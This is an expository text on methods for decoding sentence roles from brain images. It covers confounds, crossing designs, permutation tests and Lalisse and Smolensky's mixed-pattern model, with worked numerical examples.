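Asking a different question also avoids the problem. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes simulated networks with a "content space", where groups of neurons encode words independently of their role. In the simulated task, a decoder uses the activity to tell whether the truck was the agent or the patient in sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". The decoder should succeed in the areas that store roles but perform at its nominal chance level of 50% in the content space, because a region that encodes only nouns can't distinguish the two sentences.

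### Correlated variables in general

Both false positives are cases of a simple rule. Suppose a region encodes variable b perfectly and encodes nothing else, while the researcher tries to decode variable a. For each value of b, the best guess is the value of a that most often occurs with it. The highest accuracy that any decoder can reach is therefore

Σ P(b) × max P(a | b)

where the sum runs over the values of b and the maximum over the values of a. It exceeds nominal chance whenever knowing b improves the best guess about a.

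| What the region encodes | What the researcher decodes | Accuracy | Nominal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (four nouns, no repeats) | Agent | 33% | 25% |
| The two nouns (no repeats) | Agent | 50% | 25% |
| The nouns (all 16 pairs) | Agent | 62.5% | 25% |
| A two-valued variable | Another, correlated with it at 0.3 | 65% | 50% |

The last row assumes that the two values of each variable are equally common, in which case a correlation of ρ gives an accuracy of (1 + ρ)/2.

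Neuroscientists call b a confound in this situation. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target and affects the imaging data. Whether a variable is a confound therefore depends on the question, so the agent can be a confound in a study of patients, and vice versa. Their main example is decoding gender from brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, and in their sample of 217 people, gender and brain size had a correlation of about 0.6. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A successful decoder might therefore be using only overall brain size, even if the researcher is interested in local differences in brain structure.

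Confounds can also come from the way a dataset was assembled. In *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging*, Varoquaux and Thirion (2014) discuss a decoder that used scans from eight studies to identify which of 22 mental concepts a task involved. It worked on new people, but its training and test scans came from the same experimental protocols, so they conclude that it may have detected the protocols instead of the concepts.

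Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a probe without any examples of the concept it is supposed to detect. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) did this with an image-recognition network in *Probing the Probes*. For the concept "horse", they trained an ordinary probe and collected horse-free pictures that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe to separate these pictures from other horse-free pictures. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the concept missing from its training pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. These second probes must have relied on features that tend to accompany the concept, such as the surroundings.

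The two probes' weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as evidence that ordinary probes also depend heavily on such features. Part of this similarity may come from using the first probe to choose the second one's training examples. The 74% accuracy is harder to dismiss, and it means that a probe's score may depend little on the concept the probe is named after.

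In language, grammatical category and word identity are strongly correlated, because many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that a probe could therefore score well on grammatical category simply by recognising words. They instead predicted the activations of language and speech models from many features together, then left out one group of features at a time and measured how much the prediction worsened. Leaving out the syntactic features worsened it even when a numerical description of each word remained among the predictors, and leaving out the word features worsened it more. This is evidence against the view that apparent syntax in these models is only word identity. It isn't conclusive, because the word descriptions may miss something that the syntactic features capture. Shen and colleagues also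 warn that a feature group's measured contribution depends on how many dimensions it has and how rich it is.

### Crossing the variables

The best-known remedy is full crossing, which uses every combination of values equally often. If each agent, including the dog, is also paired with itself as patient, the average over patients is the same for all four agents. Their templates are then identical in a region that encodes only patients, and agent decoding falls to chance (25%).

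Fully crossing agents and patients requires sentences such as "the dog chased the dog", which are odd and may produce a separate response to the repeated word. Full crossing also makes the other false positive worse. In a region that encodes nouns without roles, accuracy at decoding the agent rises from 50% to 62.5%, because the agent in a sentence with two dogs must be a dog. Drawing agents and patients from separate lists of nouns makes full crossing easy, but a decoder could then identify every agent from its noun alone, and the experiment could no longer distinguish a region that encodes roles from one that encodes only nouns.

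Role is also confounded with word order in English, because the agent comes first in an active sentence. *Decoding words during sentence production*, which used electrodes on the surface of the brain, included passive sentences such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula" to separate role from order. In the region that controls speech movements, the words could be decoded in the order people spoke them, even when the character acted upon came first.

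Some variables are hard to cross. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior during outcome devaluation*, four geometric shapes always led to a picture of a house and four others to a picture of a face, so a decoder that seemed to detect the expected picture might have been detecting the shapes. The researchers ran a control analysis on two groups of trials that differed in their shapes but matched in everything else, including the number of houses and faces. Above-chance decoding between these groups would have suggested that the decoder was detecting the shapes.

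The variables have to be crossed within the data used to fit each decoder, and balancing them across participants is not enough. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed why in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*. Suppose participants use two rules in a task, and half of them find the first rule harder while the other half find the second harder. The difference in difficulty cancels in the group average, but a decoder fitted to one person can use a difference in either direction to tell the rules apart. Its accuracy rises above chance whichever rule that person finds harder, so averaging accuracies across participants does not cancel the confound.

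In Todd and colleagues' experiment, a standard decoding analysis appeared to show representations of task rules in the prefrontal cortex, but the effect disappeared when they controlled for differences in reaction time. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, applied similar controls to their own data and found that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding. The two results are compatible because the size of such a confound depends on the task and the participants. Woolgar and colleagues accept that decoding trades specificity for sensitivity, but they don't consider this a reason to return to less sensitive methods.

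In a passage quoted by Discover, Todd and colleagues object to conclusions of the form "Brain region A represents information X" but not to "Brain region A can predict behavior Y". Similarly, the 33% accuracy for agents can be read as real prediction of the agent from the region's activity. The error would be to conclude from it that the region encodes agents.

Even a fully crossed experiment can give wrong results when the data are split for testing. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example with two conditions, A and B, and four scanner runs. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. The measurement is 10 for the first trial in each run and 20 for the second, whatever the condition. Over all four runs, A and B both average 15, as they should.

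A decoder trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets 0% accuracy. If the run left out has A first, two of the three training runs have B first, so the training averages are about 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B. In the test run the values are 10 for A and 20 for B, so the decoder assigns both to the wrong condition. The same thing happens whichever run is left out. Görgen and colleagues solve this by leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, which gives exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random also gives 50% on average, but in this small experiment individual results would be 0%, 75% or 100%.

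Drift in the recordings can also cause false positives. *Neural representations of the content and production of human vocalization*, which measured the brain's magnetic fields, counterbalanced each cue's appearance and meaning. The researchers still worried that the response to each cue might shift independently over a session and look like information about the cue's meaning, so they left out the first 250 milliseconds after the cue and checked that their decoders worked from one session to another.

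### Correcting the data afterwards

Researchers can try to balance an unbalanced experiment by discarding data. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* did this for the direction of people's responses and the rule they were following, repeating the analysis on 100 randomly chosen subsets of trials.

Snoek and colleagues found that discarding data can itself introduce bias. They removed people from their gender dataset until brain size and gender were almost uncorrelated, which eliminated 46% of the sample for one type of scan. In many cases decoding improved, although having less data and no help from brain size should have made it worse. Using simulations, they traced the improvement to the selection, which tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. This bias may not affect every method of choosing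 subsets, but it is a good reason to test a method on simulated data first.

A second method keeps all the data and subtracts from each voxel the part that a regression predicts from the confound. Snoek and colleagues found that this could push accuracy significantly below chance if they fitted the regression to the whole dataset before splitting it. A relationship that vanishes in the full dataset can have opposite signs in the training and test parts, as in Görgen and colleagues' example. The problem disappeared when they fitted the regression to the training data alone, separately for each split, and applied it to the corresponding test data. They recommend this version over the other methods they tested. But a linear regression removes only linear effects, so a decoder that can use nonlinear effects may still use the confound.

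### Finding the real chance level

A researcher can work out how much accuracy a confound would produce instead of removing it. One way is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and repeats the analysis on each shuffled dataset. In the four-noun example, shuffling the agent labels freely would put chance at 25%, so the 33% from a region that encodes only patients would look like evidence that it encodes agents. The researcher should instead shuffle within levels of the other variable, exchanging agent labels only among sentences with the same patient. No shuffled sentence then has the same noun in both roles, so the decoder also scores 33% on the shuffled data.

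Shuffling this way protects only against the variable it holds fixed. In a region that encodes nouns without roles, the real labels give 50%, while labels shuffled among sentences with the same patient give no more than 33%, so the region would pass the test. To catch this case, the researcher has to hold the pair of nouns fixed and shuffle only which of them is the agent, which gives 50% for the shuffled labels as well. Each extra variable also divides the data into smaller groups. If every value of the target occurs with a different value of the confound, as with the shapes and pictures, each group contains only one target value and shuffling within it changes nothing.

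Simulation is more flexible. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the complete analysis on artificial data that contain only one variable from the experimental design, as well as on pure noise and on measurements such as reaction times. In their four-run example, replacing the scans with the trial number gives the telltale 0%. A researcher studying agents could replace each scan with a pattern for its patient and find, before scanning anyone, that the agent decoder reaches 33%. Simulation can also reveal problems that are hard to foresee. Görgen and colleagues discovered that a linear decoder can exploit a difference in variance between two conditions, which is a risk in an experiment where people pressed one button four times as often as the other.

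A simulated chance level depends on what the simulation assumes about the region. The 33% figure assumes a perfect patient signal, so for real data the simulated signal should be just strong enough to match the observed accuracy for patients. The researcher also has to decide which confounds to simulate. An agent accuracy of 40% would be too high for a region that encodes only patients, but a region that encodes the nouns without their roles could easily produce it.

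## How a mixed-pattern model is built and why it removes interference

Lalisse and Smolensky address interference by including the patient in the model when decoding the agent, and the agent when decoding the patient. They use this mixed-pattern model to predict the activity for a whole sentence, then compare the prediction with the brain image. The single-pattern model follows the same steps but leaves out one role.

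### Coding the sentences

A regression needs a numerical description of each sentence. With four nouns, the obvious description has eight indicators, four for the agent and four for the patient. Each indicator is 1 if its noun fills its role and 0 otherwise. For each voxel, the regression estimates how much each indicator adds to the activity, along with an intercept that is the same for every sentence.

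These nine terms are collinear, meaning that some of them are exact combinations of the others. Every sentence has one agent, so the four agent indicators always add to 1, which is also the value of the intercept term. The same is true of the four patient indicators. Raising the intercept's coefficient by 5 and lowering every agent coefficient by 5 would leave all the predictions unchanged, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well.

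For k variables with n values each, only 1 + k(n − 1) of the terms are independent, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove. Two roles and four nouns give seven. The regression can therefore keep the intercept and three indicators per role without losing anything. Lalisse and Smolensky drop the indicators for the man as agent and the girl as patient, which leaves six:

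| Sentence | Agent: girl, dog, cat | Patient: man, dog, cat |
|---|---|---|
| The man chased the girl | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The dog chased the girl | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The dog chased the cat | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| The cat chased the dog | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

"The man chased the girl" is the baseline sentence, with a code of all zeros. Its predicted activity is the intercept, which equals a(man) + p(girl). The coefficient for the dog as agent is the change from that baseline, a(dog) − a(man), and the coefficient for the cat as patient is p(cat) − p(girl). Adding the three gives the prediction for "the dog chased the cat":

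[a(man) + p(girl)] + [a(dog) − a(man)] + [p(cat) − p(girl)] = a(dog) + p(cat)

The prediction is a sum of two patterns, although the regression does not estimate either one separately. A different baseline would change the coefficients but not the predictions.

### What the coefficients can show about orthogonality

No other coding would recover the individual patterns. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that when vectors are sums with one part per variable, the parts are never unique. Requiring each variable's parts to average to zero makes them unique, but each part then describes a value relative to the others in the set, so the dog's pattern would change if the experimenter replaced the man with a horse.

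Using only sentences with one agent and one patient limits what an experiment can show about orthogonality. Suppose the two agent patterns are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the two patient patterns are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which is a disjoint code. Adding (0, 1) to both agent patterns and subtracting it from both patient patterns changes the agents to (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and the patients to (0, 0) and (0, −2). All four sums stay the same, but the inner product of (1, 1) and (0, −2) is −2. The data therefore can't distinguish the two sets of patterns, though only the first is orthogonal.

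In both sets, changing the agent moves the activity by (2, 0), and changing the patient moves it by (0, 2). An experiment can therefore test whether changes in the agent are orthogonal to changes in the patient, which is how Uselis and colleagues define orthogonality. Requiring each role's patterns to average to zero gives an equivalent test. The patterns in the earlier two-unit examples already average to zero, so the two definitions agree there.

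The sentences also have to vary enough for a regression to separate the effects of the two roles. Lalisse and Smolensky's data have no sentence with the same noun in both roles, but the twelve remaining noun pairs still determine all seven coefficients. With only a dog and a cat, excluding repeats would leave two pairs. The dog would be the agent exactly when the cat was the patient, so a regression could not attribute a difference in activity to one role or the other.

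### Estimating the noise

Lalisse and Smolensky whiten the images with a procedure that *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) describes for brain recordings in general. They estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the noise, adjust the estimate, and multiply each image by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of Σ. If two voxels had independent noise with standard deviations of 2 and 1, this would only halve the first voxel's activity. When the noise is correlated, it also mixes the voxels so that their noise becomes uncorrelated.

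The adjustment is necessary because the matrix is large and the data are limited. A region of 200 voxels has 20,100 separate variances and covariances. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte shrink the estimate towards a diagonal matrix, which keeps the variances and reduces the covariances.

Lalisse and Smolensky estimate Σ from each model's residuals, the activity it leaves unexplained. The single-pattern model's residuals include the patient signal, so the two models whiten the same images differently. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes estimating Σ instead from how repeated measurements vary around their mean. If the repeated measurements were all of the same sentence, neither role would contribute to the variation, and both models could use the same whitening.

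### Fitting the two models

The mixed-pattern regression has seven coefficients per voxel, and the single-pattern regression for agents has four (an intercept and three agent indicators). Every voxel uses the same indicators, so whitening the images before the regression gives the same result as whitening the coefficients afterwards. Whitening therefore only changes the coordinates of the fitted patterns, and it mainly affects how the model later compares its predictions with an image.

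If the model leaves out the patient, its prediction for each agent is the average of that agent's training images. When the experiment uses all sixteen pairs equally often, every average includes the same mean patient pattern, which does not affect the differences between agents. Trager and colleagues prove that in this balanced case, simple averages also give the best-fitting additive model.

Without repeated nouns, the averages are not equivalent to the additive model, because the dog's average lacks p(dog). As a result, a region that encodes only patients gave 33% accuracy for agents. The mixed-pattern regression attributes the variation due to patients to the patient indicators, so the agent coefficients are zero apart from noise. Its predictions for the four candidate agents are then nearly identical, and accuracy falls to about 25%.

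A regression produces coefficients even if the activity is not a sum of patterns, so researchers need to check how much of the variation the sum explains. Uselis and colleagues did this for image-recognition models, using properties such as an object's shape, size and colour as the variables. After whitening, the additive model had an R² of about 0.4 to 0.6 on three sets of images, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The additive model therefore explained much of the variation but left a large part unexplained.

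### Decoding the agent

Suppose the models have been built this way using four of the five verbs, and the held-out image is for "the dog blocked the cat". To decode the agent, Lalisse and Smolensky give the mixed-pattern model the true patient, the cat. The model then predicts the activity for each possible agent (the man, the girl, the dog and the cat) with the cat as patient. Lalisse and Smolensky correlate each prediction with the held-out image across voxels and choose the agent with the highest correlation. To decode the patient, they fix the dog as agent and vary the patient.

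The single-pattern model gets no information about the patient, and otherwise it decodes in the same way:

| | Single-pattern model for agents | Mixed-pattern model |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients per voxel | 4 | 7 |
| Residuals used for whitening | noise and patient signal | noise |
| Prediction for candidate k | average image for agent k | aₖ + pⱼ, where j is the true patient |
| Candidates | 4 agents | 4 agents |
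| Measure of match | Pearson correlation | Pearson correlation |

The models therefore differ in their fitted patterns, their whitening and the information they have about the test sentence. Any of these can affect the difference in accuracy.

One of the mixed-pattern model's four predictions, the one with the cat in both roles, is less reliable than the others because that pair never occurred in the training data. If the twelve pairs that did occur are equally frequent, the error variance of this prediction is 10/7 times that for any of those pairs. The four candidates are therefore not quite evenly matched, and 25% is only an approximate chance level.

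### How the interference cancels

The cancellation is easiest to see if we measure the match by squared distance instead of correlation. Assume that the fitted patterns are exact, and that the sentence has agent i and patient j:

y = aᵢ + pⱼ + ε

For candidate k, the mixed-pattern model predicts aₖ + pⱼ. Subtracting this from the observation removes the patient completely:

|y − (aₖ + pⱼ)|² = |aᵢ − aₖ + ε|²

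Without noise, the distance is zero for the true agent and positive for every agent with a different pattern. The strength of the patient pattern and its angle to the agent patterns do not affect this result.

The single-pattern model predicts aₖ alone, so its squared distance is

|y − aₖ|² = |aᵢ − aₖ + pⱼ + ε|²

Multiplying this out gives |aᵢ − aₖ|², which favours the true agent, plus 2(aᵢ − aₖ) · pⱼ, which may favour any candidate. This second term is the interference, and it is zero for all pairs only if the differences between agent patterns are orthogonal to the patient patterns. The remaining terms are noise or are the same for every candidate.

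In the earlier four-observation example, the observation (−0.8, −2.4) has agent +, which contributes (1, 0), and patient −, which contributes −3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−1.8, −2.4). The single-pattern model's squared distance is 9.0 for the right agent and 5.8 for the wrong one, so it picks the wrong agent. The mixed-pattern model adds the known patient's contribution to both candidates, which gives predictions of (−0.8, −2.4) and (−2.8, −2.4). The squared distances are now 0 for the right agent and 4 for the wrong one, so the model picks the right agent.

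### Why the length of the prediction matters

Adding the patient to the prediction is not sufficient by itself. Suppose we measure the match by the inner product, also known as the dot product, of the observation and the prediction:

y · (aₖ + pⱼ) = y · aₖ + y · pⱼ

Because the patient is fixed, the last term shifts every candidate agent's score by the same amount and doesn't change their order. If both models use the same agent patterns and whitening, their choices of agent must therefore always match.

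In the example, the single-pattern model's dot products are −0.8 for the right agent and 0.8 for the wrong one. The known patient adds 7.2 to each, giving 6.4 and 8.0. The mixed-pattern model still chooses the wrong agent by the same margin of 1.6.

Squared distance works because it also takes the length of the prediction into account. Write t for a prediction. Then

|y − t|² = |y|² − 2 y · t + |t|²

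Since |y|² is the same for every candidate, choosing the smallest distance means choosing the largest value of y · t − |t|²/2. *ECE531 Lecture 4a* (Brown, 2011) gives the same rule for signal detection, where a receiver compares a whitened observation with two known signals. Subtracting |t|²/2 corrects for a signal having a large inner product with the observation only because its norm is large.

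For the mixed-pattern model, this correction contains the interference:

|aₖ + pⱼ|² = |aₖ|² + |pⱼ|² + 2 aₖ · pⱼ

Half of the last term is aₖ · pⱼ. The dot product y · aₖ includes the same quantity, because y contains pⱼ, so subtracting |t|²/2 removes it exactly. What remains is

aᵢ · aₖ − |aₖ|²/2 + ε · aₖ

plus terms that are the same for every candidate. In the example, the squared lengths of the predictions are 6.4 and 13.6. The corrected scores are 6.4 − 3.2 = 3.2 for the right agent and 8.0 − 6.8 = 1.2 for the wrong one. The wrong agent had a large dot product because its pattern points partly in the same direction as the patient's, which also makes the combined prediction longer.

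Lalisse and Smolensky use correlation, which divides by the length of the prediction instead of subtracting half its square. Two units are too few to illustrate this directly, because any Pearson correlation between two pairs of unequal numbers is either 1 or −1. The cosine, which does not subtract the means, shows the effect of the division:

| Candidate agent | Prediction | Dot product | Length | Cosine | Squared distance |
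|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + (right) | (−0.8, −2.4) | 6.4 | 2.53 | 1 | 0 |
| − (wrong) | (−2.8, −2.4) | 8.0 | 3.69 | 0.86 | 4 |

The wrong agent scores best by dot product, but the right one scores best by both cosine and squared distance. Without noise, the true prediction is identical to the observation, so its cosine with the observation is always 1. Another candidate can match this only if its prediction points in the same direction.

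In Appendix B, Lalisse and Smolensky use dot products to explain the difference between the models, leaving out the normalising factors for simplicity. These factors, which are the lengths in the denominator of the correlation, remove the interference. Their analysis of the brain images uses correlations, so the omission affects their explanation of the method but not their results.

### Correlation loses part of the signal

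Correlation and squared distance are not equivalent once there is noise. Correlation depends on the prediction's direction, not its length, so it can't detect an effect of the agent that only makes the activity stronger or weaker overall. When the patient's pattern is very strong, every prediction points almost along it. Only the part of the agent's pattern at right angles to the patient's can still change the direction, and that part has a length of 0.8 in the example.

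With a noise level of 0.5, the cosine's accuracy therefore approaches Φ(0.8/0.5), or 94.5%, as the patient grows stronger. A linear probe that has no information about the patient has the same limit. Squared distance uses the whole agent pattern and reaches Φ(1/0.5), or 97.7%, which is the accuracy of the best probe when the patient never changes.

For a patient of amplitude 3, the full comparison is:

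| Method | Has the true patient? | Accuracy for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pattern, no whitening | no | 53% |
| Single-pattern, ideal whitening | no | 94.7% |
| Mixed-pattern, dot product | yes | 53% |
| Mixed-pattern, cosine | yes | 94.4% |
| Mixed-pattern, squared distance | yes | 97.7% |

"Ideal whitening" here means whitening with the exact covariance of the single-pattern model's residuals. Knowing that covariance exactly would take far more data than a real experiment provides. Still, the single-pattern model's 94.7% is slightly better than the mixed-pattern model's 94.4% with the cosine, so overlapping codes do not guarantee that the mixed-pattern model will do better.

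Pearson correlation discards slightly more information than the cosine because it subtracts each vector's mean across voxels. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte keep the mean in their framework because a region's average activity may encode some properties, such as the intensity of a stimulus. If the dog as agent raised the activity of every voxel equally, the correlation would not change.

### The cost of supplying the patient

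The mixed-pattern model's accuracy measures how well one could decode the agent if the patient were already known. Another brain region that receives this activity would not normally have separate information about the patient, and neither would a researcher trying to work out what someone was reading. The accuracy is therefore useful as a test statistic to compare with the single-pattern accuracy on the same images, not as a measure of how well the agent could be decoded from the activity alone.

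The difference can be very large. The region that encodes which two nouns occurred but not their roles produces c(dog) + c(cat) for any sentence about a dog and a cat. The additive model fits this region perfectly by using the same pattern for each noun in both roles. When the model is given the true patient, the cat, its prediction for the dog as agent matches the observed pattern exactly (a cosine of 1). The cosine is 0.71 for the cat as agent and 0.5 for the man or the girl. The decoder therefore always identifies the agent correctly, although the region contains no information about who did what. The experimenter supplied all the role information by giving the model the true patient.

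Information theorists deliberately use a similar device. *Sum Capacity of the Gaussian Interference Channel in the Low Interference Regime* (2008) concerns two transmitters whose signals interfere at two receivers. To find an upper limit on how much information the transmitters can send, it uses an imaginary "genie" that gives each receiver extra information. If the genie supplies the other transmitter's signal, all the interference is removed and the limit is easy to calculate, but the receivers then have too much information for the limit to be tight. Lalisse and Smolensky's decoder is given the true patient, which removes interference in the same way.

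### Scoring all the pairs

A mixed-pattern model can also decode without this help. Instead of fixing the patient, it predicts the activity for every combination of agent and patient, and chooses the pair whose prediction is closest to the observation. In the two-unit example there are four pairs, and their squared distances from (−0.8, −2.4) are:

| Agent | Patient | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
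| + | + | 36 |
| + | − | 0 |
| − | + | 25.6 |
| − | − | 4 |

The closest pair has the right agent and the right patient. With a noise level of 0.5, this method still identifies the agent 97.7% of the time, because the patient's signal is so strong that the decoder almost never mistakes it. Supplying the true patient would add almost nothing here. In the region that encodes nouns without roles, supplying it raises accuracy for agents from 50% to 100%, because the predictions for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" are identical and joint scoring can only guess between them.

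Joint scoring has a long history in communications engineering, where many users' signals often arrive at one receiver. *Fifty Years of MIMO Detection* (2015) reports that until the early 1980s, engineers widely believed a receiver could treat the other users as random noise and use only a filter matched to the signal it wanted. This is much the same as decoding agents with a single-pattern model. In 1983 Sergio Verdú proved that a receiver can do substantially better by detecting all the signals together. The paper explains that the filters for the other users contain useful information about the wanted signal unless all the signals are orthogonal when they arrive.

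The drawback is the number of combinations. Two roles and four nouns give only sixteen pairs, but ten variables with four values each would give more than a million combinations. If the decoder were given the true values of the other variables, it would need only four predictions for each variable it decoded.

The most probable pair does not always contain the most probable agent. Suppose that, given the observation, the probability is 0.4 for dog and cat, 0.3 for man and cat, and 0.3 for man and girl, with the agent named first. The most probable pair has the dog as agent, but the man is the more probable agent, at 0.6. A decoder meant to identify only the agent should therefore add up each agent's probabilities over all possible patients before choosing.

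Engineers have methods that need less computation and work in stages. *Performance comparison of multi-user detectors for the downlink* describes one that detects the strongest interfering signal first, reconstructs its contribution and subtracts it from the received signal. In the two-unit example, a single-pattern decoder correctly identifies the patient as −. Subtracting (−1.8, −2.4) from the observation leaves (1, 0), which is the pattern of the + agent. But if noise caused the decoder to choose + for the patient, subtracting (1.8, 2.4) would leave (−2.6, −4.8), and the decoder would get the agent wrong too.

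## From a mixed-pattern advantage to non-orthogonality: the argument and its premises

When the mixed-pattern model decodes more accurately than the single-pattern model on the same images, Lalisse and Smolensky conclude that the agent and patient patterns are not orthogonal and that the two roles share voxels. Their argument for reading such a mixed-pattern advantage this way runs as follows:

1. Each image is the sum of an agent pattern, a patient pattern and noise.
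2. If every agent pattern is orthogonal to every patient pattern, the patient does not change the order in which either model ranks the candidate agents.
3. Both models then choose the same agent for every image, so they are equally accurate.
4. A difference in accuracy therefore means that some agent and patient patterns are not orthogonal.
5. Patterns on disjoint sets of voxels are always orthogonal, so the two roles must share voxels.

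The argument depends on several conditions that brain data may not meet.

### Do the patterns add?

A voxel violates the additive model if its response to a combination of agent and patient can't be predicted from its responses to each. This is called nonlinear mixed selectivity, and it can make a disjoint code look non-orthogonal. Suppose one unit rises or falls by 1 with the agent and a second rises or falls by 1 with the patient. A third unit adds 4 when both variables have the value +, and nothing otherwise. The additive regression has no term for the combination, so it attributes part of the third unit's response to each variable. The fitted patterns are (1, 0, 1) for the agent and (0, 1, 1) for the patient, which are 60° apart. Without the third unit, they would be disjoint.

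Combined responses can also produce the opposite result. Suppose a region has four units, each responding to one combination of two agents and two patients. No unit responds separately to the agent or the patient, but the regression still fits patterns proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which are orthogonal. Both models decode every agent correctly, so a researcher might report an orthogonal code in a region where the patterns don't add.

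Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, looked for such responses in 13 people viewing pictures from eight categories, including faces, cars and chairs. In one task, participants pressed a button when a picture was from a different category than the others around it. In the other, they pressed it when the same picture appeared twice in a row. Taylor and Xu trained classifiers to distinguish the categories during one task and tested them during the other, a method called cross-decoding. Accuracy should drop if the category patterns depend on the task. It dropped in several parietal regions and in part of the object-recognition pathway, but not in the early visual areas taken together.

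Such a drop is weak evidence against additivity because, as Taylor and Xu point out, an additive code can also cause one if it is not orthogonal. In the earlier two-unit example, the agent adds ±(1, 0) and the patient adds ±(1.8, 2.4). If the patient is always − during training, the two agents produce (−0.8, −2.4) and (−2.8, −2.4), so the classifier puts its boundary at −1.8 on the first unit. When the patient changes to +, the agents produce (2.8, 2.4) and (0.8, 2.4). Both are on the same side of the boundary, so accuracy falls to 50%. But changing the agent still moves the activity by (2, 0) for either patient value, as the additive model requires.

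To test additivity more directly, Taylor and Xu used a method called pattern difference decoding. They subtracted the activity for one category from the activity for another, separately for each task, and trained a classifier to tell which task a difference came from. If the patterns add, the differences are the same in both tasks apart from noise. The classifier succeeded in four parietal regions and one object-recognition region. The evidence against additivity was strongest in the superior intraparietal sulcus, where 8 of the 13 participants individually showed a significant effect.

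The effect was much weaker than the coding of category and task, and most regions did not show it. So an additive model is a reasonable first approximation for these two variables. But the responses of neurons that prefer different combinations could cancel out within a voxel, as Taylor and Xu acknowledge, so the neurons may depart from additivity more than the scans show.

The evidence from language differs between brain regions. Frankland and Greene (2019), in *A representational asymmetry for composition in the human left-middle temporal gyrus*, reanalysed the sentence data that Lalisse and Smolensky used, training a separate classifier for each verb. In part of the left middle temporal gyrus, they could decode who was chased or scratched (the patient), but not who chased or scratched them. The patient patterns there appeared to be specific to the verb. In a neighbouring part of the superior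 temporal gyrus, the patient patterns carried over between verbs, as Lalisse and Smolensky's model requires.

Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, found a similar division using 240 new sentences about six animals. They compared a model with a pattern for each noun in each general role (such as the moose as agent) to one with a pattern for each combination of noun and verb (the moose as chaser). In the left mid-superior temporal cortex, where Lalisse and Smolensky's regions are, only the general-role model predicted the activity in a significant cluster of voxels. The support is fairly weak, because the result was no longer significant (p = 0.078) when they chose the voxels using other participants' data. In the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, only the noun-verb model predicted the activity.

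Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, studied two-word phrases such as "ski jacket". They combined data from 85 people in four studies and compared similarities between brain images with similarities between phrase vectors. One model produced each phrase vector by adding two word vectors derived from text. Another multiplied the word vectors component by component, which keeps the features that the words share. In BA45, a region of the left inferior frontal gyrus, composition resembled this kind of intersection, which counts against simple addition of word meanings. This result doesn't show that the voxels multiply their responses, because the model multiplies the word vectors.

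None of these language studies tests for responses to particular pairs of agent and patient, which are the combinations that matter for Lalisse and Smolensky's argument. The existing data would allow such a test, because the experiment included all four pairs with the dog or the man as agent and the girl or the cat as patient. Pattern difference decoding could check whether replacing the man with the dog changes the activity in the same way for both patients.

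### Patterns of different lengths

Lalisse and Smolensky's derivation assumes that all patterns have about the same length. Without this assumption, even a disjoint code can produce a mixed-pattern advantage. Suppose the dog as agent adds (1, −1, 0, 0) and the cat as agent adds twice as much, (2, −2, 0, 0). The patient adds either (0, 0, 1, −1) or (0, 0, −1, 1), and all four combinations occur equally often.

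The single-pattern model's templates are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 0, 0). Pearson correlation doesn't depend on a vector's length, so both templates match every image equally well and the decoder performs at chance. With the first patient, the mixed-pattern model predicts (1, −1, 1, −1) for the dog and (2, −2, 1, −1) for the cat. These vectors point in different directions, so the model identifies every agent correctly when there is no noise. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, even though the two roles share no units.

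Squared distance avoids this problem. If the codes are orthogonal and both models use the same patterns and whitening, squared distance ranks the agents identically in the two models, whatever the lengths of the patterns.

### Are the two models fitted equally well?

The two models also differ in the precision of their predictions. Suppose each of the twelve noun pairs occurs once and the noise in each voxel has a variance of 1. The single-pattern model averages three images for each agent, so its prediction has a noise variance of 1/3. For a pair that occurred in the data, the mixed-pattern prediction has a noise variance of 7/12. Much of this noise is common to all the candidates and does not affect their ranking. The estimated difference between two agents has a variance of 2/3 in the single-pattern model and 3/4 in the mixed-pattern model, which slightly favours the single-pattern model.

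The candidate with the same noun in both roles has the opposite effect. Its prediction is less reliable, with a variance of 5/6. It is also never the right answer, so accuracy rises if the decoder chooses it less often than the others. In a region with many voxels and only independent noise, the mixed-pattern decoder chooses this candidate about 22% of the time. The other three share the remaining 78% equally, so the decoder picks the right agent 26% of the time, compared with 25% for the single-pattern decoder.

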